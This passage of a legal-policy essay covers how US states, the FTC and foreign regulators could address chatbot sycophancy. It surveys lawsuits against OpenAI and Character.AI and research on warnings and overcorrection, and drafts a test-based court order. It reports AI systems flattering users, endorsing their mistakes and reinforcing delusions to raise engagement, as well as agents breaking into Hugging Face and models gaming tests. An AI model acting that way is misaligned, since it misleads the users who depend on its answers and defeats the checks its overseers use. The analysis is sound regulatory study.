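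If the company has advertised nothing, a chatbot's false answer isn't enough for a case. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which involved a man who lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court refused to create a general exception to First Amendment protection for false statements. The main opinion accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or other valuable benefits. An enforcer might argue that users' return visits are such a benefit, but no court seems to have ruled that way.

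A state could instead require a notice. Courts are fairly lenient about required notices in commercial speech if the notices are purely factual and uncontroversial. A notice that an assistant "agrees with you more than the facts justify" would probably fail, because the company would have to condemn its own product. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) think a state might lawfully require companies to publish a model's existing system prompt, but they doubt that today's benchmarks are reliable enough for required reporting. Still, a test result such as "Version B endorsed 30% of mistaken claims in our test" is closer to a plain fact than an admission of flattery is.

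The table gives the test a court would probably apply to each kind of rule, assuming that chatbot answers are speech.

| Rule | Probable test | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit for minors | Intermediate scrutiny | Whether the limit blocks too much useful speech |
| Ban on choosing between versions by return visits | Intermediate scrutiny or a rational basis | Whether the choice is an editorial one |
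| Ban on false advertising about candour | No protection for the advertisement | Whether the claim is specific enough to be false |
| Compulsory notice of test results | Lenient review | Whether the test is uncontroversial |
| Ban on excessive praise in answers | Strict scrutiny | Whether a court accepts Justice Kagan's distinction |

### Could the same power police opinions?

If a state can punish excessive agreement, somebody has to decide how much agreement is justified. On abortion or immigration, that means deciding who is right. Officials who disliked an opinion could test chatbots only with users who held it, then fine the companies whose chatbots agreed too much. A cautious company would make its chatbot argue with those users or refuse to discuss the subject.

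The political examples in the FTC's proposal make this worry plausible. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say a later commission could use the same theory against answers on climate science or vaccines. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer because the papers had promised the truth. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that, without constitutional protection, a government could bar chatbots from recognising more than two genders.

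However, much flattery doesn't express anyone's opinion. If a model gives the café's correct break-even point when asked neutrally, but a different, more pleasing one when the owner mentions her own guess, the state can object to the second answer without dictating what the answer should be. The owner's right to receive information also gives some support to regulation. She asked for an assessment of her figures, and she can't look for a better one if she doesn't know that her guess changed the result. The law already holds accountants liable for careless advice, and nobody thinks this controls their opinions.

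Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different rules. A state has little opportunity to censor if it regulates only claims that can be checked, applies the same test whatever the user believes, and proves either harm or a broken promise. Punishing "excessive" validation of political or religious views would give it ample opportunity, and courts should stop a state from doing that.

### Section 230

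Section 230, the 1996 statute that social networks rely on, is a weaker defence. It covers information from "another" content provider, and a company counts as a provider if it helped create the information, even in part. Version B's false "yes" comes from the company's own model. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have said it doesn't protect what a chatbot generates. Character Technologies didn't rely on it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the Garcia case. A company would have a better argument if its chatbot had only quoted a web page, or if another user had written the flattering lines.

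### The federal push against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also told the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state rules on AI outputs, which prompted the agency's proposed policy statement. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

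The order's exemption for child safety applies only to a bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress. The bill would override conflicting state AI laws, but not otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. The exemption doesn't expressly prevent the task force from suing over a children's chatbot law, and there is no separate exemption for chatbots. The flattery clauses in Washington, New York and California would have a good claim to the exemption because they protect minors, but a law protecting adults from flattery would not.

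The FTC argued in its July 2026 proposal that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with the FTC Act. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that the FTC had named no state law that requires deception. The ACLU called the proposal a "thinly veiled attempt" at preemption. EPIC argued that only Congress can override the states here.

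ICLE's criticism is more telling because ICLE favours a uniform national policy on AI. It explains that a federal statute can override state law without an express provision if the statute occupies a whole field, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. The FTC Act has long operated alongside state consumer protection acts, so it doesn't occupy the field. ICLE knows of no state AI law that would force anyone to break the FTC Act, and it doesn't think the FTC can show obstruction merely by citing the Act's general purpose of protecting consumers.

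Even if the FTC were right, its theory would hardly affect laws on flattery. The maker of version B could comply with California's law by making B praise children less, which wouldn't deceive anyone. New York's ban might also prevent some deserved praise, but withholding praise isn't deceptive either.

Congress could override these laws but has so far declined to. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation in July 2025, and Republicans dropped another attempt from a defence bill that December. At the end of July 2026, EPIC reported that Congress had passed no law preempting state AI legislation, and none appears to have passed since. States can therefore enforce their chatbot laws as they take effect, unless a court blocks them. A company asking a court to do that has a much better argument under the First Amendment than under the FTC Act.

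## What have regulators and courts done so far?

Most enforcers have used general consumer, privacy and safety laws against chatbot makers without waiting for the new chatbot statutes. Several American complaints now describe flattery, but in most of these cases it serves as evidence of how the product draws people in, and the main charge is that the company lied about safety, mishandled children's data or sold a dangerous product.

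A complaint contains only one side's account, and a settlement usually leaves the accusation undecided. Only a judgment or a regulator's formal decision can establish that a company broke the law.

### The Federal Trade Commission

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots work as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits. The question about engagement comes close to covering engagement-driven flattery, but the announcement concerned companionship and children and didn't mention flattery.

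The FTC sent these orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of an offence. Such studies are slow. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 but did not publish its report until September 2024.

Subpoenas are a more serious step, because the FTC uses them to investigate possible violations. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Flattery isn't among those subjects, though a request about safeguards could turn up launch reviews and test results that mention it.

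The FTC has obtained a settlement over claims about the quality of a chatbot's advice. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The case did not involve flattery, but the same approach would work against a company that advertised version B as a frank adviser without testing that claim.

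### The states' letter and subpoena

In a December 2025 letter to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, state attorneys general made flattery a main subject. In the copy published by the Iowa Attorney General, they expressed "serious concerns about the rise in sycophantic" and delusional outputs. They asked for safeguards and warned that companies without them might be breaking state law.

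The letter imposes no duty or fine, but it could matter in a later case. In Florida, for example, penalties depend on what a company should have known, and a company that received the letter would find it hard to argue that flattery was an obscure technical problem.

The states subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026, reportedly seeking records on retention and sycophancy. The subpoena is part of an investigation and doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

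### The cases against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection and privacy laws. The reported claims are mainly about child safety and data rather than flattery.

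The same month, Character.AI agreed to settle Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide. Judge Conway had refused to dismiss the case in 2025, but at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore established nothing about what the chatbot did to Garcia's son, and the settlement ended the case before a jury could decide.

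### Where flattery appears in Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Its complaint contains 171 paragraphs of background and factual allegations, followed by ten legal claims. The Miami Herald reports that the complaint "repeatedly returns" to sycophancy. Five of the 171 paragraphs use the words "sycophancy", "sycophantic" or "flattered".

Paragraph 80 calls sycophancy a design feature that is particularly dangerous for adolescents. In paragraph 84, the psychologist Anne Maheux warns that agreeable chatbots may lead young people to expect that friends, partners and parents will never disagree with them. Paragraph 112 gives Steven Adler's figures on Allan Brooks's conversations.

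The Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI comes closest to alleging engagement-driven flattery in paragraph 104, where the state accuses the company of making money by having ChatGPT affirm whatever users tell it. The state alleges that OpenAI designed this behaviour to draw people into longer conversations "regardless of truth or safety". In the next paragraphs, it adds that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions.

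Paragraph 169 links "enhanced sycophancy" in GPT-4o to five named users, including Brooks and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. It quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was referring to the update of 24 and 25 April 2025. Raine died on 11 April, before that update, and Brooks's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. ChatGPT may well have flattered them both, since Altman described more than one update as too sycophantic, but Florida would still need evidence about the versions they used.

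The ten counts mention flattery only indirectly:

| Count | Claim | Wording closest to flattery |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Unfair and unconscionable practices | Features that "promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use"; false human emotions that win users' trust |
| III | Deceptive practices | False claims about safety and ability; a false appearance of human characteristics |
| IV | Unfair collection of children's data | None |
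| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | None; the claims concern unsafe design, poor testing and missing warnings |
| VII | Defective design | A safer chatbot "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint" |
| VIII | Failure to warn | None; the dangers listed include addiction and cognitive decline |
| IX | Fraud | None; the claim concerns OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe |
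| X | Public nuisance | None; the harms listed include AI addiction |

Each of the ten counts in Florida's complaint begins by repeating all 171 paragraphs, so flattery is formally part of every claim. But none of them mentions it directly, and Florida could win on all ten without a judge deciding whether ChatGPT flattered anyone.

In its design-defect count, Florida argues, among other things, that OpenAI could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. This count gives the state its best opportunity to rely more on the chatbot's flattery, because a less flattering OpenAI model would be good evidence that such a design was available. The complaint doesn't identify such a model.

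Many of the injuries Florida describes have little to do with flattery. It alleges that ChatGPT told a student that a dangerous combination of drugs was safe, explained to a gunman how his weapon worked, and insulted a suicidal man. Flattery is much clearer in the allegations about Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant whom ChatGPT told that he could fly if he truly believed it. A verdict based on the drug advice or the shooting would help Florida but set no precedent on flattery.

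The deception count could also have included a case like the café owner's. One OpenAI advertising campaign showed ChatGPT helping a family tamale business with pricing and other tasks. Florida objects that such advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It could have added that the errors may tend to match what the owner hopes to hear, but its examples of unreliability are mostly invented court cases, bad tax advice and misreported news.

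Florida has drafted its unfairness claim to survive either reading of state law, citing the broad test and also alleging each part of the stricter federal one. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General described the state's separate criminal investigation as ongoing. Prosecutors opened it after reading the chat logs of the gunman at Florida State University, so it isn't about flattery either.

### The October lawsuits

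On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints. The same outside lawyers helped bring the cases. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

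The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT's "overly agreeable" design encourages trust and longer use. The states also accuse OpenAI of abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

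Flattery has a clearer role here than in Florida's counts, because it explains why people would believe the bad advice. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a flattering chatbot more, which gives this explanation some support. The states would still have to show that the people in their examples trusted ChatGPT because it flattered them.

Some of the complaints add their own claims. Montana invokes its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That would isolate a teenager even if ChatGPT never praised or agreed with her.

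OpenAI's public reply focused on children. It pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections introduced in August, and called for industry-wide policies. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may predate that version. That timing could weaken the case for a court order, which mainly governs future conduct, but it wouldn't erase penalties for past violations. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and Common Sense Media reported that some of its protections don't work as intended.

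Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a consumer protection case over claims that ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

### California's two sets of cases

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack, not over flattery. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge every major laboratory faces.

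The suit is still a useful comparison because it, too, is partly about false assurances of safety. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests. California's own flattery clause isn't in force yet.

Private plaintiffs have focused more on flattery. In the *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Tech Justice Law, 2025), Allan Brooks accuses OpenAI and Altman of designing ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" while knowing that it would cause some users depression and psychosis. Adam Raine's parents, who sued in August 2025, listed "heightened sycophancy" among the features they say made their son dependent on ChatGPT.

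This difference follows from what each kind of plaintiff has to prove. A state can win by showing that a safety claim was false. Someone who sues over an injury has to identify a defect in the product, and a chatbot's tendency to agree is a natural candidate when the chat log is full of agreement. They must also prove that the defect caused the harm. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had misused the product, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

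Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, and its partners had brought a dozen cases against OpenAI in California's state courts before October 2026, and filed four more on the same day as the eight states. Many of these cases are now part of a single coordinated proceeding before one judge. The plaintiffs can pursue the same internal documents together, which should make them cheaper to obtain. That judge's view of whether flattery can be a design defect could also affect many families.

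### Outside the United States

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Florida's complaint describes a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, a town in that province, by someone who had talked extensively with ChatGPT.

Italy's data protection authority took the best-known action against a companion chatbot. In February 2023, it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It was concerned that an app that influences people's moods could increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile adults. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis for using people's data, not adequately informing users about that use, and not checking their ages. Unlike the American allegations, these are findings, but they concern data protection and did not depend on whether Replika flattered its users.

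In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which enforces consumer law, began investigating whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. After DeepSeek promised better warnings, the authority closed the case in January 2026 without fining the company or finding that it had broken the law. The case could be a model for one on flattery, because the authority treated the unreliability of the chatbot's answers as something customers need to know about.

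South Korea also had an early case under data protection law. In 2021, its privacy regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay ₩103.3 million for training Lee Luda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student, on private messages without proper consent. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary notice against Snap in 2023 over its My AI chatbot, and closed the case the following year after Snap assessed the risks more thoroughly.

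Other regulators have focused on sexual content and self-harm. In August 2025, Brazil's federal attorney general's office demanded that Meta remove chatbots that posed as children and engaged in sexual conversation. Two months later, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protect children from sexual and self-harm content. In January 2026, the European Commission and Britain's Ofcom each opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok.

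None of these actions accuses a company of flattery. In the EU, this is partly because OpenAI's systemic-risk duties for ChatGPT don't begin until January 2027. China relies more on control before release. Providers of public chatbots there must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, so officials can demand changes without bringing a public case.

### Why enforcers choose different cases

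The cases regulators bring usually depend on their legal powers. Italy's data protection authority can fine a company for lacking a legal basis to use data, but it has no general power to punish bad advice. American attorneys general enforce broad consumer protection acts, so they can combine safety claims, addiction, children's data and flattery in one complaint. This also lets them mention flattery without having to prove it.

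Access to documents also affects which claims a state can prove. Florida's complaint says the state has personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, and makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief". Florida can prove from a social media post that OpenAI promised to keep teenagers safe, but not that OpenAI built in flattery to increase engagement. A state with limited evidence therefore has a good reason to make the false promise its main claim. If the June subpoena produces internal records, a later complaint could be quite different.

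Penalties are also easier to calculate for unlawfully collecting children's data than for flattery, because the affected children are easy to count. Florida estimates that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum for the same count would be $25 million. In a flattery case, the parties would first have to argue over whether a violation is a message, a conversation, a user or the release of a model.

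The American cases also reflect politics. All eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, although a Republican president is trying to limit state regulation of AI. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had submitted more than 150 bills (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). By relying on general consumer law, these states also avoid much of the argument over whether Washington can override AI-specific laws.

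Both parties support protecting children, and a suit over false safety claims raises fewer free speech problems than one over excessive agreement with adults. Meta's August settlement with nearly every state also gave the attorneys general a recent success to copy. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska told Opsahl that he wanted Nebraska parents on a jury to decide what harm the state had suffered. Such a jury is more likely to respond to a child's death than to a ten-point difference in how often a chatbot endorses mistakes.

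A complaint like Florida's would pose little threat to the company behind version B if the company had made no safety promises, handled data lawfully and caused no serious injuries. An enforcer would instead have to make flattery the main claim.

### Results so far

None of the cases below that have ended produced a finding on flattery. DoNotPay and Character.AI settled, DeepSeek made promises, and the decisions against Luka and Scatter Lab were about data. Florida and the eight October states are pursuing similar claims in nine courts, so judges could disagree about whether flattery is a deceptive design, a defect or neither.

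| Authority or claimant | Law | Alleged practice | Is flattery named? | Status | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2025 | FTC Act, section 6(b) | None; a study of companion chatbots | Not in the announcement | Inquiry | None |
| FTC, 2026 | Consumer protection law | Possible violations by Anthropic and OpenAI | Not among the reported subjects | Investigation | None |
| FTC against DoNotPay | FTC Act, section 5 | Untested claims about a "robot lawyer" | No | Settled, 2025 | $193,000 |
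| State attorneys general, letter to 13 companies | State law | Sycophantic and delusional outputs | Yes, as a main subject | Warning, December 2025 | None |
| Group of states | State investigative powers | None yet; a demand for OpenAI's documents | Reportedly yes | Subpoena, June 2026 | None |
| Garcia against Character.AI | Product liability and other claims | A design that contributed to a suicide | Not decided | Agreed to settle, January 2026 | Not public |
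| Kentucky against Character.AI | Consumer protection and privacy law | Endangering children | Not in the reported claims | Filed January 2026 | Not decided |
| Florida against OpenAI | Consumer protection act, negligence, product liability, fraud and nuisance | False safety claims and a dangerous product | Yes, in the facts but in no count | Filed June 2026 | Up to $10,000 per violation sought |
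| Eight states against OpenAI | State consumer protection acts; privacy law in some | False safety claims and misuse of children's data | Yes, as supporting evidence | Filed October 2026 | Not decided |
| Texas against OpenAI | Consumer protection law | Harmful advice and addiction | Not in the reported claims | Filed October 2026 | Not decided |
| California against OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Unsafe testing of AI agents | Not part of the main allegations | Filed November 2026 | Civil penalties sought |
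| Brooks against OpenAI | California civil claims | An addictive, deceptive and sycophantic design | Yes, in the central accusation | Amended complaint, December 2025 | Not decided |
| Italian data protection authority against Luka | EU data protection law | Unlawful data use and no age checks | No | Violation found, 2025 | €5 million |
| Italian competition authority against DeepSeek | Consumer law | Unclear warnings about false answers | No | Closed with commitments, 2026 | None |
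| South Korean privacy regulator against Scatter Lab | Personal Information Protection Act | Training on private messages | No | Violation found, 2021 | ₩103.3 million |
| Australian eSafety Commissioner | Online Safety Act | None; questions about protecting children | No | Notices issued, 2025 | None |

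## What could a rule or court order require of a company?

No court or regulator appears to have ordered a company to make a chatbot less flattering. The most detailed list of what such an order might contain is in a letter that state attorneys general sent to 13 AI companies on 9 December 2025. Its 16 demands range from on-screen warnings to product recalls, but none sets a limit on how much flattery is allowed. An order would need such a limit and would have to avoid making chatbots cold or argumentative.

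### The attorneys general's demands

Forty-two attorneys general signed the letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes.

In the text published by the Iowa Attorney General, the states ask companies to test models for harmful flattery before release and publish the results. They want a permanent warning on the screen where people type, and a recall if a company can't stop dangerous flattery. They also ask companies to name the executives responsible, let outsiders audit their models, log incidents publicly and notify users who received harmful answers. The people who rate answers would be trained to recognise flattery.

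Many of these demands closely follow a list that three former consumer protection officials published five weeks earlier in Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025). One demand, to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", is the same in both.

No company appears to have published a formal reply to the states' letter. Microsoft and Google declined to comment, and Meta and Apple did not immediately respond (Rozen, 2025, *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general*). OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the states' concerns (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). But the work it described was about recognising users in distress, which is a different problem from a chatbot agreeing with a bad business plan.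 When the states subpoenaed OpenAI six months later, it said it was cooperating "constructively" (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

The table compares the main remedies, including some that the letter doesn't mention.

| Remedy | How it would work | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Users discount what they hear | Some lost visits | Users believe the warning and follow the advice anyway |
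| Tone settings | Users choose how warm or blunt the chatbot is | Design work | The warm setting also agrees more |
| Ban on listed tactics | The company removes named behaviour | Low for farewell messages, high for agreement | The company finds an unlisted tactic |
| Limits on engagement data | Training stops rewarding approval or return visits | A useful sign of quality | Flattery still comes from raters' preferences |
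| Tests before release | A version that flatters too much stays off the market | Delay, and writing good questions | The model learns the test, or contradicts everyone |
| Outside audits | An independent tester checks the company's results | A fixed fee, heavy for small developers | The company picks a lenient auditor |
| Record-keeping | Regulators can see what staff knew | Storage and privacy risks | Staff stop writing things down |
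| Penalties | Flattery stops being profitable | Falls on the company | The penalty is smaller than the gain |

### Do warnings protect people?

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot always took their side. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner throughout the chat. The mildest banner identified the chatbot only as an AI. A stronger one added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

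The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them slightly less inclined to return. But people who saw these banners were about as convinced that they were in the right as those who saw none, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, but it is evidence against Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that people who expect flattery discount it, at least when the subject is their own behaviour.

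Other research suggests that people can recognise manipulation and still fail to resist it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which people noticed that an assistant was steering them but still often chose the product it promoted. In their own trial, people with no protection followed 71.7% of the recommendations that a chatbot made using flattery and other dark patterns. Briefing people beforehand made no significant difference. When a separate program warned people as soon as it detected a dark pattern, they followed 53.7%. Making people write a reply to each warning gave no clear further benefit.

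That trial had only about 30 people in each group and covered five dark patterns together, so it is modest evidence about flattery, but it suggests a timely warning may work better than a permanent banner. A company that can detect a flattering answer in time to warn about it could usually correct the answer instead, so live warnings make more sense in an independent tool, such as a browser extension.

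Companies may still prefer disclaimers because they don't require changes to the product itself. When Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, the company pointed to "robust disclaimers" telling users not to rely on its characters for professional advice, according to News From The States. The banner experiment gives a court reason to doubt that such notices are enough. A banner might change the company's incentives more than its users' judgement. If it eliminated version B's extra return visits, the company would have less reason to choose B over A.

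A notice about a particular answer would be more useful. Georgetown Law suggests copying an FTC order that required Flo, a period-tracking app, to notify its users. The café owner could act on a message correcting her break-even point from 50 customers to 80. But to send it, the company would have to search stored conversations for mistakes, which would be expensive and intrusive.

### Tone settings, listed tactics and training data

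Joshi and colleagues recommend letting users adjust a chatbot's social and emotional manner, with simulated emotion off unless they ask for it. This would preserve the support some people value. But tone can affect accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that when users stated a false belief, models trained to be warmer had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models. The gap was slightly larger when users also expressed emotion. A company may still be able to offer warmth without false agreement, but it should have to test each setting for this problem.

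A ban on listed tactics works well for tactics such as a guilt-inducing farewell, which a company can find and delete, but less well for agreeing with the user, which is often correct. Which products a rule covers also matters. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. A court order can name the product, but it should also cover any replacement.

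A rule or court order could also control what goes into training, but deleting the flattering examples may not work. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer one model's answers to another's. Although each example looked neutral, how sycophantic the trained model became depended strongly on the difference in sycophancy between the two models that wrote the answers. Filtering out suspicious examples didn't solve the problem unless it removed a large part of the data.

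An order could instead forbid the company from using return visits or thumbs-up ratings to train its chatbot or choose between versions. Internal records would show whether it obeyed. But a total ban would discard useful information, so I think a better rule would let the company use engagement data only to choose among versions that have already passed a flattery test.

### The risk of overcorrection

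A model that learns to resist users' unsupported objections may also learn to ignore evidence that it is wrong. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models in two situations. In one, the model gave a correct answer and the user objected without evidence, so a good model would keep its answer. In the other, the model gave a wrong answer and then received evidence for the right one, so a good model would change its answer.

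Training Llama 3.1 to withstand pressure on fact-checking questions reduced how often it gave in by 33 percentage points, but also reduced how often it accepted real evidence by about 50 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helped, but the two abilities still didn't improve together in seven of 16 combinations of model and question set.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found a similar problem. Models fine-tuned against flattery accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections. Training the models' reasoning instead raised acceptance to between 65% and 80%, and the models still resisted flattery. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) adds that models can resist flattery without rejecting valid corrections when they have enough space to finish reasoning. The trade-off therefore isn't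 inevitable, but a test that counts only false agreement would reward a model that also rejects valid corrections.

### What users missed about GPT-4o

OpenAI has reduced flattery by withdrawing the April 2025 update, adding sycophancy tests and training GPT-5 to be less validating. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, calling newer models "cold" and "robotic". According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced early in 2026 that it would end developers' access that February. The paper's title suggests that its assessment of the models did not support the complaint about lost empathy.

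Some users grieved intensely over losing GPT-4o. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared it to a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." But attachment was only part of the reaction. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 27% of 1,482 posts expressed an emotional bond with the model. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o and objected to losing it without notice, while others thought GPT-5 was less creative. Paying customers felt they should be able to choose their own tools.

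A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 8,500 described experiences with GPT-4o, and slightly more were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. These posts came from people who cared enough to write, so they don't represent all users. They also don't show how many people missed false agreement rather than warmth, creativity or a familiar routine.

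An order could reduce this kind of loss by requiring notice and a transition period when a company replaces a mildly flattering model, but it shouldn't delay the withdrawal of a model that encourages self-starvation. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also suggest chatbots could offer several perspectives or ask questions that help people think through a problem. Either might feel kinder than flat contradiction, but their experiment tested only labels.

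### Audits, small developers and penalties

Georgetown Law criticises OpenAI for publishing occasional snapshots based on measures it chose itself. An outside auditor approved by a regulator could correct this if the regulator could see the full results. A regulator would learn more from a signed record of each release decision, with the test results attached, than from the complaint statistics that the states also want companies to publish.

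Fixed costs are hardest on small developers. A $50,000 audit would cost five cents for each of version B's million users, but $50 per user for an app with 1,000 users. Exempting every small developer would also exempt small companion apps whose users may be especially dependent on them. But many small developers build on a larger company's model, so a rule could let them rely on that company's test results unless they had changed how the model behaves.

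Florida and Kentucky are asking courts to make companies give up profits and pay civil penalties (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026); Bloomberg Government). Suppose each of B's 10,000 extra daily visits earns the company five cents, or $182,500 a year in total. If the company had to give up only that sum when caught, it could still expect to profit, because it might not be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the surrendered profits and penalties together would have to exceed $730,000 to make the flattery unprofitable.

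### A sample order for version B

A first draft might read:

1. From 1 March 2027, the company may not offer an assistant that endorses more than 22% of users' mistaken claims.
2. Before releasing a version, the company must test it on 1,000 messages that each contain a mistaken claim.
3. The company must report the results to the regulator by 31 March 2027.

The limit is version A's rate of 20% plus a tolerance of two percentage points. Version B, at 30%, would fail.

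The company could pass without changing B, and the café owner would still get the same bad advice. The order lets the company write the questions, so it could make half of them about capital cities. If B endorses 10% of mistakes about capitals and 30% of the others, its average is 20%.

The company could also pass the test easily by training B to reject users' claims more often. Suppose users make 1,000 claims, 800 right and 200 wrong. The original B endorses 60 of the wrong claims and, for simplicity, all the right ones. The retrained B endorses only 10 of the wrong claims but rejects 200 of the right ones, so it gives 210 bad answers instead of 60.

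A better order would be:

1. From 1 March 2027, the company may release a new or changed version only if it passes the test below with the memory, standing instructions and tone settings that users will have. This also applies to any product that replaces the assistant. The company may return to a version that has already passed at any time.
2. A tester approved by the regulator must use 4,000 unpublished questions that both the new version and version A answer correctly when asked neutrally. At least 1,000 must concern money, 1,000 health and 1,000 law. The tester asks each question again with a mistaken claim and then, in a separate conversation, with a correct one. On 1,000 further questions that both versions get wrong, the tester supplies sound evidence for the right answer.
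3. Compared with version A, the new version may endorse at most two percentage points more mistaken claims overall, and five points more in any one subject. It may reject at most two points more correct claims, and its rate of accepting sound evidence may be at most five points lower.
4. The company may use return visits, time spent or user ratings only to choose among versions that have passed.
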